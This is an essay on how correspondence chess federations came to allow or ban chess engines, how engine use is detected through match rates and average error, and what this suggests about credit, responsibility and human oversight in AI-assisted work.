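# Correspondence Chess and Chess Engines: Lessons for Credit and Oversight in AI-Assisted Work

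## Correspondence chess before and after strong engines

In correspondence chess, players send each other their moves by post, email or web server, with days or weeks to think about each one. It dates back to at least 1804, when a Dutch officer in The Hague was playing a colleague in Breda by letter. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), founded in 1951, runs the world championship. In the more familiar over-the-board chess, two people sit face to face under a clock and get no outside help.

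Around the end of the twentieth century, anyone could buy a chess program that gave better advice than most experts. Correspondence players think at home, so nobody could see who was using one. The ICCF came to permit such programs, while some national bodies kept bans and tried to enforce them. Correspondence chess has a longer record of dealing with this problem than mathematics, law or medicine, where people now work with AI systems whose part in the result is often just as hard to see.

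### How a game works

In a postal game, Black receives White's move on a card, sets up the position at home and thinks about a reply. The *Official USCF Correspondence Chess Rules* (2003), from US Chess, the American national federation, require the reply card to repeat White's move, give Black's answer, and record the dates and the days each side has used. To save an exchange of cards, a player can add conditional moves ("if you put your bishop on b5, I push my a-pawn"), which are binding unless the opponent plays something else. A legal move stands once it is sent, even if it was a slip of the pen.

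Under the same rules each player has 30 days for every 10 moves, or three days a move, and carries unused days forward. FIDE (2026), the international federation for over-the-board chess, allows 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, or three minutes a move, in its 2026 world championship match. The ICCF had the same 30-day limit in its older postal rules, but ICCF (2026) now gives players 50 days per 10 moves on its server and 40 by post, not counting time in the mail. To discourage stalling, days beyond the twentieth on a single server move count double, so a player who thinks for 23 days uses up 26. Some events use another formula. KSzGK's *Rules and reminders*, a guide to the ICCF's jubilee tournaments, describes a clock that starts at 30 days and gains three with every move.

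Correspondence players play many games at once, so few spend three whole days on one position. Paul Keres, one of the strongest players never to become over-the-board world champion, wrote that he once had 150 postal games running, a figure that Chess History's *Correspondence Chess* reproduces.

Email and then the web replaced the postcard. The first world championship final by email began on 20 April 2004, according to ICCF's *President's Column* (2004), and the federation's own server ran its first test tournament that July. ICCF's president remarked at its congress that autumn that play that once took many years now finished in months or even weeks, according to the minutes (ICCF, 2004). The server keeps the clocks, lists games awaiting a move and registers results. Its designers decided at the outset that it would not evaluate positions, as ICCF explained in an account of the system.

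Correspondence players choose their moves in private, whether they send them by post or through a server. In over-the-board chess, an arbiter is in the room, and players need the arbiter's permission to leave the venue. The director of a correspondence event, by contrast, works from documents. In US Chess events, for example, a player with a complaint submits the moves and supporting documents. These can show that a move was late, but they are much less useful for showing who or what chose it.

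A win scores one point and a draw half a point for each side. Games end in draws when the players agree to one, when the same position occurs three times, or when fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, among other ways. A decisive game is one that somebody wins. From results, federations calculate ratings, which are numbers that estimate playing strength. In the Elo system, the classic method in chess, a player rated R_A who meets an opponent rated R_B has an expected score of

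E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 200-point rating advantage gives an expected score of about 0.76 per game. Players gain points when they score above expectation and lose points when they score below it. A rating therefore measures the results of the moves submitted under a player's name, regardless of who or what chose them.

### Help before engines

During an over-the-board game, FIDE's Article 11 forbids players to use notes, sources of information or advice, or to analyse on another board. In correspondence chess, most of this was normal practice. Players analysed on a spare board, kept notebooks and built up libraries. US Chess allowed books and periodicals but not help from other people.

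Hans Berliner's result in the 5th world correspondence championship shows what a player could do with such equipment. Berliner, an American who later became a computer scientist, won the final, which ran from 1965 to 1968. *Hans Berliner (1929-2017)* (Harding, 2017) reports that he played one game against each of sixteen opponents, winning twelve and drawing four. He scored 14 points, three more than any other player, and no winner of an ICCF final has equalled that margin since. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives his result as "+12", which is chess shorthand for wins minus losses, not the number of points.

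Berliner estimated the work at three or four hours for every move in the final. At that rate, sixteen games of forty moves would take around two thousand hours, or a year of full-time work. He checked his analysis by leaving his notes on each position closed when the opponent's reply arrived, analysing afresh, and only then comparing the two. If they agreed, he went deeper, and if they did not, he knew that the position needed hard work.

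The score probably does not reflect near-perfect chess. Edwards, a later world champion, ran his own old correspondence games through modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. Berliner won his most famous game, against the Soviet theoretician Yakov Estrin, with a sacrificial attack. Harding reports that current engines do not rate the attack highly, but Estrin could not refute it with months to think. A three-point margin was possible because strong players still made mistakes and a stronger one could punish them. Now that engines catch most of the mistakes, a large share of top-level games end in draws.

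Harding adds in passing that Estrin "probably had helpers". Whether he did is unknown, but the uncertainty itself shows that hidden assistance was possible in correspondence chess well before computers could supply it. However, few human helpers were strong enough to matter, and a helper had to be willing to spend months on somebody else's game.

### Engines and tablebases

An engine is a program that analyses a chess position and recommends moves. It generates possible moves, then the replies to them, then the replies to those, and scores the positions where it stops. The score is usually in units of a pawn, so +1.0 means that White stands roughly one pawn better. The engine then works backward through this tree of moves, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself, and recommends the move with the best resulting score. Because the tree grows enormously with every extra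 move, engines also skip branches that cannot change the choice.

The number is an estimate, and an engine can improve it by looking further ahead or by better judging the positions where its search ends. Looking further ahead takes computing time, and a correspondence player has days of that. For decades programmers wrote the rules for judging positions by hand. The newest engines use neural networks, which learn to score positions from very large numbers of examples.

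Chess programs improved slowly at first. Claude Shannon published a design for one in 1950, and in 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM mainframe could play a whole game at about eight minutes a move. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no program would beat him within ten years, and none did. By 1978 a special-purpose machine named Belle could examine some thirty million positions in three minutes. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game in 1988. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the return match in 1997.

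Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov mattered less to correspondence players than the programs they could run on their own computers, because Deep Blue was never for sale. According to Edwards, publicly available engines were still too weak to influence play meaningfully when he won the North American Invitational in 1996. Commercial programs soon reached grandmaster strength. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Stockfish added its own neural network in 2020 and is free to download.

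A tablebase is a database that gives the exact result, rather than an estimate, for every position with up to a set number of pieces, currently seven including the kings. Programmers build it backward, starting with every checkmate, then adding every position one move away from a forced checkmate, and so on until only the draws remain. The ICCF accepts these results as proof, so a player who reaches a seven-piece position on the server can claim the win or the draw. A tablebase win counts even where the fifty-move rule would make the game a draw. Since anyone can look these endings up online, KSzGK warns players that dragging one out may count as bad conduct.

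### Research or outside assistance

The old rules allowed players to do research but not to get help, and they never separated the two cleanly, so a ban on engines does more than restore those rules.

In 1970, the rules of correspondence chess barred help with the game in progress but allowed any amount of help that was already in print. A player who found the current position in an opening manual could copy the recommended move, even though it was someone else's. Nobody objected, because the manual's author had published the move for everyone and had not been thinking about this particular game. A friend who suggested the same move during the game would have broken the rules.

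Computers made that distinction harder to draw, as the wording of the US Chess rules shows. The 2003 version allowed players to use computers only for record keeping. US Chess (2004) also allowed databases and explained that the forbidden programs were "chessplaying algorithms". The later rulebook chapter, US Chess (2021), still allows databases and bars programs that "evaluate a move", whereas the earlier texts referred to evaluating a game. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), which runs separate events with and without engines, reasoned similarly. One version of its *Rules of play* treats a database of existing games and analysis as equivalent to books, as long as it does not generate original moves during the game.

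Databases of recent correspondence games are full of moves that engines chose, so a player who follows such a game gets engine advice without starting an engine. CCLA's 2022 server rules address this with a cut-off date. In events without engines, players may safely follow published correspondence games from before 1980 and published over-the-board games from any year. If they follow later correspondence games or published computer analysis, they will probably fail the league's engine test. The cut-off is crude but reasonable, since no engine of the 1970s was worth consulting at this level. The rules still let in some engine analysis, because today's grandmasters use engines to prepare their over-the-board openings.

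Honest players find the boundary puzzling. In a forum post on the free chess site Lichess, *Question about Fair Play in Correspondence*, one player quoted the site's permission to use books and opening databases and asked whether it covered annotated games, games that the engine Leela had played in training, or ChessDB.cn. Edwards describes ChessDB.cn as a Chinese online database that gives evaluations of every opening move and variation. A player who consults it is looking something up, as in a manual, but is also reading an engine's evaluation of the position on the board.

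Tablebases raise the same difficulty more clearly. They closely resemble reference works, but they settle the choice of move more completely than any reference work has. CCLA lists them with the forbidden software, while the ICCF has its server check claims against one. I think both bodies understand what a tablebase is, but they disagree about how much of the game a player should have to work out alone.

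### Credit, responsibility and oversight

Arguments about chess engines often conflate credit, responsibility and oversight. Credit is recognition for a result, such as a title, a rating or authorship of a paper. Responsibility is the duty to answer for a result and to bear the penalty if it is wrong. Oversight is human review of a machine's output by someone with the power and the ability to correct it.

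Berliner found the moves himself and would have been responsible for any losses, and the only review was his own second look at each position. There was therefore no need to consider credit, responsibility and review separately in his case.

A player who enters every position into an engine and sends its first choice is still fully responsible for the result, as Berliner was, because the player loses the game and the rating points if the engine errs. But the player earns no credit, because the human contribution, meaning the difference a person makes to the result compared with the machine working alone, is zero. The player also exercises no oversight, despite being free to reject any move.

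Suppose instead that the player studies each recommendation for hours and overrules the engine once, with a worse move. Despite all that work, the player's contribution is negative. Some people will still want to give credit for the effort, or for the willingness to exercise judgement. Others will say that a title should go only to someone whose decisions improved the play. They disagree about what titles are for, and more data on engines will not settle that.

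Responsibility is easier to arrange because a federation can assign the result to the person whose name is on the game. But this does not make that person better at spotting bad moves. To find out whether human review improves the play, we need to compare what the player and the engine achieve together with what the engine would have achieved alone.

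## How the international federation came to allow engines

The ICCF's 1999 rules for email play neither banned nor permitted engines. The common assumption that the ICCF once banned engines and later gave up fits national bodies better. By early 2016, US Chess and the CCLA still had rules against engines but had each opened a new event that allowed them, according to *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* (2017), a page of blog posts that an American critic of engine-assisted play wrote between 2015 and 2017.

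A player who consults an engine is cheating if the rules ban it, while explicit permission leaves the opponent no grounds for complaint. When the rules don't mention engines, players have to guess whether they may use them, as ICCF email players still did in 1999, and an official who receives a complaint has no rule to apply.

### Rules and minutes from 1984 to 1999

Harding (2003) recalls in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* that commercial chess computers played very weakly in 1981, when he wrote a book about them. By 1985 they were a big business, with large sales every Christmas.

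The federation's published accounts of its meetings in the 1980s do not mention chess computers. ICCF (1984), ICCF (1988) and ICCF (1989) deal with new member countries, medals for long service and relations with FIDE. These short summaries could easily have left out a discussion of chess computers, so the omission is weak evidence that none took place. In 1990 the federation's president, H. Mostert, brought up computers and fax machines, but as new ways to send moves. ICCF (1990) records that Mostert wanted younger officials to take on the work this would bring.

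The minutes of the late 1990s are much fuller. Delegates met in Buenos Aires in September 1997, four months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. They discussed computers at length, but the record of their debates does not mention software that chooses moves. According to ICCF (1997), they heard that email tournaments were growing rapidly and that some email players disliked the federation's numeric notation. They also heard that the tournament office needed software, and approved up to $5,000 for it.

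A year later in Riga, officials came close to discussing engines when they complained that postal title tournaments were taking too long. ICCF (1998) lists as one cause that players had become stronger, so more games reached complex endgames. Engines may have contributed, since players who use them to check for blunders tend to survive longer. But the average rated tournament had grown from three years to six over four decades, and for most of that time players had no engines worth consulting.

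The clearest evidence is the playing rules for email tournaments that ICCF (1999) attached to the minutes of its congress in Thun. None of the thirteen sections, which cover matters such as time limits, leave and illegal moves, deals with help from a computer. The rules dealt with the computer as a means of sending moves, and they required a player whose hardware or software failed to tell the tournament director immediately.

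The same rules applied FIDE's Laws of Chess "where applicable". That phrase probably did not bring in FIDE's rule against outside advice, which could be read as a ban on engines, because the rule also bars notebooks and spare boards, and nearly everyone in the federation would have been breaking it. If so, no rule covered engines.

A player who suspected an opponent of using an engine could still complain to the tournament director, who could decide anything the rules did not cover. Either player then had 14 days to appeal. But no rule prohibited engines, so a director who penalised a player for using one would have had to create the offence in the same decision. When play had to stop before a game was finished, both players could submit analysis to support a claim to a win or a draw, and the rules did not limit how they produced it.

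Any delegate who wanted the next revision of the playing rules to cover engines would have had to submit a proposal by 31 October 1999. Officials warned that late proposals might have to wait until 2004.

The federation was also losing players, which was a more pressing worry. In 1998 ICCF reported that entries in its World and European tournaments had fallen from almost 5,000 to 2,000 in twelve years, while an internet group called IECG had gathered about 5,000 email players in four years. Congress accepted that attracting such players was fundamental to the future of correspondence chess. At the next congress Ragnar Wikman, the deputy president in charge of rules, argued that rules should serve the customer and not the reverse. He was not talking about engines, and the minutes do not connect engines with recruitment. Still, the federation needed new players and hoped to find them online,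 so it had little to gain from investigating what software they used.

### Engines become accepted practice

By the end of 2003, at least one well-informed player was writing about engines as ordinary equipment. Harding, who had represented Ireland at the 1998 and 1999 congresses, explained in a magazine column that a correspondence player can consult books and databases and "may even use a computer himself" to check analysis. "May" could mean that the rules permitted this or only that some players did it, but Harding did not suggest that it was improper.

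By early 2010 the ICCF clearly allowed engines, but some players did not know this. *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* reproduces a message in which an American player asked the federation for a refund. "I did not realize the ICCF allows computer engines until this evening," the player wrote, adding that the rules page should make this clear. The player also wanted to leave the federation and have the records made anonymous.

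This is only one player's complaint, reported by a critic of the ICCF. But the player had held an ICCF membership number since 2006 and had used it to play in American events that forbade engines. Apparently, someone could use the ICCF's server for about four years without learning that the federation's own tournaments allowed them. The ICCF's position is now clear. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards, the former world champion, calls engine use "fully legal" under the federation's rules.

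### Why allow them?

Players and officials have offered several reasons for permission, and some are better than others.

In the 1990s many players thought engines too weak to matter. In December 2003, Harding still believed that a skilful human could outplay a computer at correspondence speed. A computer's advantage was greatest in blitz, where each side has five minutes for the game, and it shrank as the players got more time. With days for each move, a human could in theory analyse more deeply than the machine. A website was testing the question that month, with a Berlin grandmaster playing six engines at once, each identified only by the name of a Roman god.

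This helps to explain why nobody hurried to write a ban, but it is no reason to permit engines once they are strong. It was also never quite right, because an engine can help a player who is better than it is. In the newspaper column *Chess*, Hartston (1996) wrote that postal players were worse strategists than the best over-the-board players, but that they could calculate so much that their tactics were close to perfect. Computers were also best at short-range tactics, so even a program with poor judgement could help with the part of the game in which correspondence players excelled.

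Another argument for allowing engines is that correspondence players had always been allowed to do research during their games. The federation encouraged this. In 1999, for instance, ICCF agreed to release its archive of games on its website in stages. Edwards describes engines alongside other research tools, including Let's Check, a service from the software company ChessBase that records the analysis its users' computers have run. With Let's Check, as with databases of recent games, it is hard to separate research from engine help.

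I think this argument shows that a ban would have awkward borderline cases, but little else. The tradition never covered a friend's help with a game in progress, which is closer to what an engine gives.

The argument from fairness is stronger. Suppose two players are equally good, but only one obeys a ban on engines. If an engine adds 200 rating points to the other player's strength, the honest player's expected score falls from 0.50 to about 0.24 per game. If it adds 400 points, the score falls to about 0.09. An unenforced ban therefore hurts honest players more as engines improve. Allowing engines gives them an even chance again without anyone having to catch cheaters, provided both players have similar machines.

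The player who wanted a refund may have been one of those honest losers. That player never finished higher than fourth in five American events between 2006 and 2009, and the blogger blames opponents who were secretly using engines. Ordinary weak play would explain the results just as well. The episode also shows a drawback of allowing engines. When the player learned that the ICCF's own events put everyone on an equal footing by allowing them, the player asked for a refund, wanting to play chess without engines.

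Fairness requires allowing engines only if a federation cannot enforce a ban, and many players doubt that any federation can. In *Using computers in correspondence chess*, Wharam, an International Master, dislikes sending off an engine's moves but calls bans unenforceable. Wharam thinks the ICCF took the only practical course by accepting that some players will use engines.

*The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess*, a blog post from July 2015, quotes an ICCF official who gave the bluntest explanation, that the federation allows engines because "there is not a good way to enforce a no computers rule". The blogger does not name the official or give a source. The quotation comes just after a comment that Tansel Turgut, an ICCF grandmaster, had posted under an article on ChessBase's news site, so it may belong to the same discussion. It is good evidence that somebody in the organisation saw the policy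 this way by 2015, but it does not show why the federation adopted the policy years earlier.

### Nickel's survey

Turgut was commenting on an open letter by another ICCF grandmaster, Arno Nickel. In June 2015 Nickel warned that correspondence chess was dying of draws, proposed a new way of scoring some of them, and asked players what they thought.

Many respondents wanted to discuss the more basic question of whether players should have engines at all. In the summary he sent them that August, Nickel wrote that they had demanded a ban "over and over again". The passages in *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* include no count, so we don't know how many players shared this demand. People who answer an open letter about a crisis are also likely to be unhappier than the average member.

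Nickel thought a ban was bound to fail. Under a strict ban, organisers would have to look for offenders and punish them severely, and he did not believe organisers could identify them. He did not object to events in which players agree among themselves not to use engines. Germany's correspondence chess federation, the BdF, and many free servers supported such events.

The obvious evidence of engine use is a player's match rate, which is the share of unforced moves, after the known opening, that agree with an engine's first choice. Some respondents wanted to convict anyone who scored above a threshold such as 70%. Nickel called this wishful thinking. Sites that police fast online games can also check how long each move took, because cheats tend to spend as long on easy moves as on hard ones. In correspondence chess, a player who takes four days to reply may have been thinking or may have been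 away. Nickel also pointed out that in quiet positions several moves may be equally good, so an honest player will sometimes choose the engine's first choice by chance. Players would also still have their databases, which makes it unclear which moves to count.

The blogger answered that a careful test leaves out forced moves and opening theory, and that no unaided human can reliably pick the best of several moves that differ by a few hundredths of a pawn. These replies are reasonable and make the match rate better evidence than Nickel allowed. But a correspondence organiser would still lack evidence from the clock, and so would have to rely more on a single statistic.

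Nickel's argument about incentives seems to me more important than the one about detection. He expected engine-free chess to work only where people play for fun and honour. He thought cheating would increase dramatically once prizes and qualifications were at stake, and he had heard reports of it even in friendly events.

If that is right, a ban suited the ICCF particularly badly, because it awards grandmaster titles and its tournaments qualify players for the world championship. A club that runs small events with little to win could accept everything Nickel wrote and still reasonably forbid engines.

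Nickel rejected a ban on engines even though he wanted the ICCF to change its policy. He found the federation's answers on the future of the game "evasive and defensive" and complained that it had not properly involved its members in the discussion. This makes his rejection of a ban more credible than an official's, since an official may just be defending existing policy.

### Default or choice?

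The blogger drew the opposite conclusion from the official's remark. The blogger replied that if the ICCF allows engines only because it cannot stop them, then centaur chess, in which a human and an engine play as a team, exists "by default, not design". Some enthusiasts, by contrast, regard centaur chess as the highest form of the game.

In July 2015 the blogger wanted the ICCF to admit its mistake and return to chess without engines, using statistical detection as FIDE was starting to do. By late August the blogger had a milder proposal, which was that organisations should run two separate divisions, each with its own rules, events and rating list, and permanently move players caught using an engine into the division that allows engines. The blogger argued that expelling offenders would be unwise because a business cannot survive by driving away its customers.

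The claim that the ICCF allowed engines by default is about half right as history. It fits 1999, when players could use engines because nobody had written a rule about them. It is less convincing for a federation that considers a ban, expects it to fail and allows engines for that reason, because that is a choice, even if the federation would have preferred a ban that worked. A better criticism is that the ICCF was slow to tell people what it had chosen, as the player who asked for a refund found out.

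The blogger also blamed engine-assisted play for a worldwide decline in participation, but something else must have started the decline. The ICCF's World and European tournaments had lost more than half their entrants by 1998, and for most of that time engines were too weak to be the cause. Engine-assisted play may still have driven some people away.

The ICCF's side of the argument came mostly from its players. Soon after Nickel's letter and survey, the federation published an interview with Ron Langeveld, its 26th world champion, which the blogger took to be its reply. "A high draw ratio in itself is not a problem," Langeveld said, and he did not think the games had become less worth playing through. Turgut had argued in his comment that humans working with engines still affected the result in a significant number of games. Langeveld and Turgut defended engine play as good in itself, which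 the official's remark did not do. If they are right, the ICCF would have reason to allow engines even if it could catch everyone who used them.

Officials also assured the blogger that excessive draws would remain a problem only for the very strongest players. In February 2017 the blogger responded by citing a section of the German championship semi-finals in which seven players had drawn all their games. The organiser could not separate them and put all seven into the final. This was one section of ten, and national semi-finalists are stronger than average, but they were not competing for the world title.

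### Every rated event must allow engines

At first the ICCF's permission did not bind national federations in their own events. That has changed in three steps since 2019.

From January 2020, ICCF required any event with players from more than one member federation to follow all of its rules, with some listed exceptions. ICCF attributes this change to proposal 2019-012. A federation could still make different arrangements for an event among its own members. From January 2025, under proposal 2024-024, ICCF extended the requirement to every event it rates, including those within a single federation. National federations could add their own rules as long as these did not contradict ICCF's.

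That wording left room for argument over whether a national ban on engines contradicted the ICCF's rules. A ban would not contradict them if they merely failed to forbid engines, but it would if they entitled players to use engines. Proposal 2025-058 settled the matter, and in the 2026 rules, the paragraph that makes ICCF's rules compulsory in rated events includes the words "including allowing the use of computers", which ICCF had not stated there before.

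The rule book's list of changes gives the proposal's number but not the arguments for it. Ratings are the most likely explanation. The ICCF has long counted some national results towards its international list. The regulations it adopted in 1998, for example, counted the finals of national championships. Suppose a player performs at 2300 with an engine and at 2000 without one. If one list covers both kinds of event, the player's rating will fall somewhere in between and predict the results of neither. A federation can avoid this by keeping two lists, as the blogger proposed, or by rating only one kind of chess, as the ICCF has done.

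National federations can still hold events without engines, but the ICCF will not rate them. The new wording does not require anyone to use an engine, and a separate rule still requires players to decide their own moves. Wharam does about 90% of his chess thinking while cycling or walking, and he can continue to do so in rated events. He already assumes in each game that his opponent will use an engine, and tries to reach positions that engines handle badly.

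## The American league that kept a ban on engines

CCLA still bans engines in most of its tournaments. CCLA's *Upcoming Tournaments* lists nine events for 2026. Eight are what the league calls traditional events, in which players may not use engines, and one is an advanced event, in which they may. US Chess has also kept a ban. ICCF's *USCF/WS/25W11*, the server page for a US Chess tournament that began in July 2025, carries the warning that "the use of a chess engine to generate moves is not allowed". Both American bodies run their server events on the ICCF's site, although the ICCF itself allows engines.

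### An honour system

CCLA's old rule set penalties for engine use ranging from loss of a game to expulsion. *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* reports no sign of any punishment in several years of results, the league's two websites or its magazine, though CCLA may have dealt with offenders privately. The director of its server events admitted to other players that the ban depended on their honour, and said that entrants were told this at the start of every event. The director thought that, except in egregious cases, players had to trust their opponents or play in the ICCF instead. Good moves alone are weak evidence of engine use, because correspondence players work hard to find them.

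US Chess members complained about how officials handled players caught cheating. One member had to play an opponent whom officials had already found to be using a computer. The player who made that accusation had learned that there was no penalty. Another member believed that three opponents in four years had cheated, and sent the correspondence director evidence against the third. The director emailed that opponent asking them to stop. These accounts are one-sided, but nobody in the discussion gave an example of a harsher penalty. Someone also pointed out that the three were only the cheats careless enough to get noticed. A player who used an engine just to check for blunders would be very hard to identify.

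The rules allowed the director to do more than ask a player to stop. In 2004, US Chess listed penalties ranging from informal reprimands and lost thinking time to forfeits and removal from an event, with a warning as the usual first step. US Chess (2021) kept the list. Both versions make the "smooth and timely completion of games" the main consideration. That aim is sensible for late replies but a poor guide for engine use, because a warning keeps the game going but leaves the opponent facing a position that an engine helped to create.

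### The player who came back

In February 2016 *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* discussed the player who had asked the ICCF for a refund on learning that it allowed engines. The blogger calls this player "Anonymous". Anonymous returned in 2014 and entered only CCLA events without engines. Anonymous won two of six events in 2014 and 2015 and never finished below fourth, which had been the player's best result until then.

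The blogger suspected that Anonymous had stopped playing honestly, and tested this with a method called Top 3. As with the simple match rate, the tester leaves out known opening moves and forced moves, but then counts how often the player's move was the engine's first choice, one of its top two or one of its top three. The blogger used Stockfish 6, searching 25 to 30 plies deep (a ply is a move by one side), and published three of Anonymous's games.

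| Game | Counted moves | Engine's first choice | One of its top three | Longest run of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, win | 28 | 11 (39%) | 19 (68%) | 2 |
| 2015, win | 24 | 19 (79%) | 21 (88%) | 12 |
| 2015, draw | 28 | 21 (75%) | 25 (89%) | 5 |

If Anonymous still matched the engine on 39% of moves, the chance of 19 or more matches in 24 would be less than one in ten thousand. But 28 moves are too few to estimate anyone's usual rate reliably, and Anonymous could have improved in eight years.

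The blogger also called the odds against a run of 12 "astronomical", which is an exaggeration. A player who matches the engine 60% of the time, independently on each move, will have a run of at least 12 in a 24-move stretch about once in 80 games. At a 40% match rate, it would happen about once in 7,000 games. The run in this game also ended in checkmate. According to the blogger, any engine would show a forced mate after the player's 38th move, and the last six moves of the run carried out that attack. Humans and engines tend to agree during a winning attack, because most other moves give up the win. Without those six moves, the match rate falls to 13 out of 18, or 72%.

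A bigger problem is that the blogger, who was campaigning for engine detection, chose which games to show. If each of the six events had at least six games, the blogger had at least 36 to choose from. An honest player with a 60% match rate reaches 19 matches out of 24 in about 4% of games, so one or two such games in 36 would be normal. With a 50% match rate, the chance of finding at least one in 36 games is about 11%.

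An honest club player probably could not match an engine's moves 60% of the time, though. *Engine question* (2009), a discussion on the playing site Red Hot Pawn, gives figures for the top three finishers in the 7th correspondence world championship, played from 1972 to 1975, before engines were useful. Estrin, the winner, matched a modern engine's first choice on 59.8% of 256 moves, and the other two matched it on 59.7% and 60.7% of theirs.

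So the blogger had good reason to be suspicious, but these games do not settle the matter. Counting every game Anonymous played in those two years would have been a much better test, because it would have covered several hundred moves and the blogger could not have chosen which ones to include.

### Random checks

CCLA later adopted much of what the blogger had asked for. From January 2020 it had a scale of penalties that ended in a permanent move to advanced events, and its February 2022 rules set out a full detection system. An official called the Games Checker examined traditional games at random, as well as any game that led to a complaint. Before the league paid any prize, the checker also examined the claimant's games. Members could report suspicions to officials but could not accuse an opponent directly.

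Under the 2022 rules, CCLA set these limits for each game:

- The player could match the engine's first choice on at most 70% of counted moves, its first two on at most 80% and its first three on at most 90%.
- The player could not match the first choice more than five times in a row, except in a forced mate or winning combination of six or more moves.
- At least one move had to fall outside the engine's top three.

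The checker skipped games with fewer than ten countable moves. For a first failure, the player got a warning and the league reversed any rating points. For a second, the player lost that game and any other failed games in the section. After a third, the league withdrew the player from all remaining games and moved them to the advanced division for life. The tournament director could not overrule the checker. The player could appeal, but this must have been difficult because the league refused to reveal which engine and computer the checker had used or how deeply the engine had searched.

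The false-positive rate is the share of honest games that fail by exceeding the limit on engine matches. Suppose an honest player matches the engine's first choice with probability p, independently on each of n moves. The chance of exactly k matches is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of n. Adding up the chances for every k above the limit gives the false-positive rate.

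| Test | Player who matches 50% | Player who matches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70% over 25 moves | 2% | 15% |
| More than 70% over 100 moves | under 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Run of six or more in 25 moves | 16% | 36% |

A player with a 60% match rate expects 15 matches in 25 moves and fails with 18, which happens by luck in about one game in seven. Over 100 moves, good and bad luck cancel out more, and the failure rate drops to 1.5%. A strong player whose six games in a section were checked separately would have a 63% chance of exceeding 70% in at least one.

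The limit on runs is much stricter than the limit on the match rate, and a fair number of ordinary players would exceed it too. Some of them would fall under the exception for winning combinations. But real moves are not independent, so long runs are more common than the table suggests. A player who has found the right plan in a sharp position will often find several matching moves in a row.

Random checks make false positives a bigger problem, because most of the games checked are honest. In a sample of 100 games, ten might be by engine users who all exceed 70% and 90 by honest players who match 60% of the time. With 25 counted moves in each game, about 14 honest games would also fail, more than the ten by engine users. With 100 counted moves, only one or two honest games would fail. CCLA's first penalty was only a warning, which limited the harm, but a few unlucky games could still lead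 to a lifelong transfer.

The same test usually misses careful cheats. In an article on cheating among top players, US Chess (2023) says that a player who consults an engine "even once or twice a game" may turn a loss into a win. If our 60% player takes two of 25 moves from an engine, the expected match rate rises only to 63%. The chance of exceeding the 70% limit rises from 15% to 24%, so the cheat still passes about three times in four.

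### Complaints instead of checks

CCLA revised its rules again in November 2024, dropping the random and prize checks. The league now investigates when a player complains.

The complainant has seven days from the end of the game to send the tournament director the evidence, including any analysis. The director passes it to an official appointed by the league's president, and the official sends it to the accused player, who has 21 days to answer. The official must decide within 30 days of learning of the dispute. CCLA puts the burden of proof on the complainant, who must show a "clear and convincing" violation. In American law, that standard is higher than a balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The official may also look at the accused player's other games in the event. Either player can appeal to the president, whose decision is final.

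The league now prefers to measure a player's average error. A program subtracts the engine's value for each move played from its value for the best move, then averages the differences in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. CCLA treats 30 to 60 centipawns as normal for members rated below 2000, and accepts 15 to 30 in games between players above 2000. A lower average suggests engine use, but the official should rely on more than one game and should not convict on quiet draws or very short games alone.

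CCLA's stated reasons for the change are practical. ChessBase sells a program that calculates average error quickly, whereas somebody has to set up a Top 3 test by hand for each game and decide which moves to leave out. The two measures also detect different behaviour. Suppose a player loses 1,000 centipawns over 25 moves, an average of 40 per move, and two blunders account for half the total. Using an engine only to prevent those two blunders would cut the average to 20, well below the normal range, but barely change the match rate. However, an honest player who happened to avoid the blunders would also average 20.

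CCLA still accepts Top 3 as a second method. Its limits have risen to 75%, 85% and 95% for players rated 2000 or above, and remain 70%, 80% and 90% for everyone else. For the honest player who matches 60% of the time, the higher limit lowers the chance of failing on first choices over 25 moves from 15% to 7%. But the league now treats five matches in a row as too many, when it previously allowed five, and 57% of that player's games would contain such a run. An official who treated a run of five as clear and convincing evidence would convict many innocent people.

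The penalties are lighter than before, at least for persistent offenders, and CCLA no longer moves anyone to the advanced division for life. A player whom the official finds guilty receives a rated loss in each game judged to involve an engine, loses any cash prize from the event, and spends a year on probation, during which the player may still enter traditional events. A second offence on probation brings a one-year ban from new traditional events. The player can then return by posting a $25 bond, which CCLA refunds after a clean year.

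The board keeps complaints, analysis and verdicts secret, and calls each case "a private dispute between the two players". Secrecy protects innocent players from public accusation, but members cannot tell how often the league upholds complaints or whether anyone enforces the ban, which was the blogger's objection in 2016. Each case also concerns other players, because an engine user in a seven-player section has five opponents besides the one in the dispute.

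Testing players only after a complaint makes a positive result stronger evidence of cheating, because accused players are more likely to be guilty than players picked at random. But people mostly complain when they lose to someone they expected to beat. A cheat who uses an engine to draw against stronger players, or who was already expected to win, may never attract a complaint.

### Nickel, the blogger and Regan

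Nickel thought quiet positions, where several moves can be equally good, made match rates unreliable. The blogger thought these positions were the most revealing, because someone who repeatedly picks the engine's favourite among near-equal moves is probably using one. If a player chooses at random among three equal-looking moves, the chance of matching the engine ten times in a row is about one in 59,000.

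The blogger is right that many such matches would be strong evidence. But an engine's top choice in a close position also depends on how long it runs. In an earlier post, the blogger tried to reproduce a surprising pawn move from a strong engine-assisted game. Stockfish ranked a bishop move first at a depth of 35 plies, and a newer version ranked a queen move first at 38. Only a colleague's faster computer produced the pawn move, at 39. A cheat with a better machine than the tester's could therefore play an engine's top choice every time and still not match the tester's results.

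The blogger's examples show that a match rate can easily mislead. In one game from an engine-free event, White matched the engine on all 14 counted moves. On four of those moves, a knight went back and forth between the same two squares as the players repeated the position. The last two came in positions that had already occurred, so they added almost no evidence. Matching the engine on the other 12 moves would still be suspicious, but a fixed percentage does not distinguish hard choices from easy ones.

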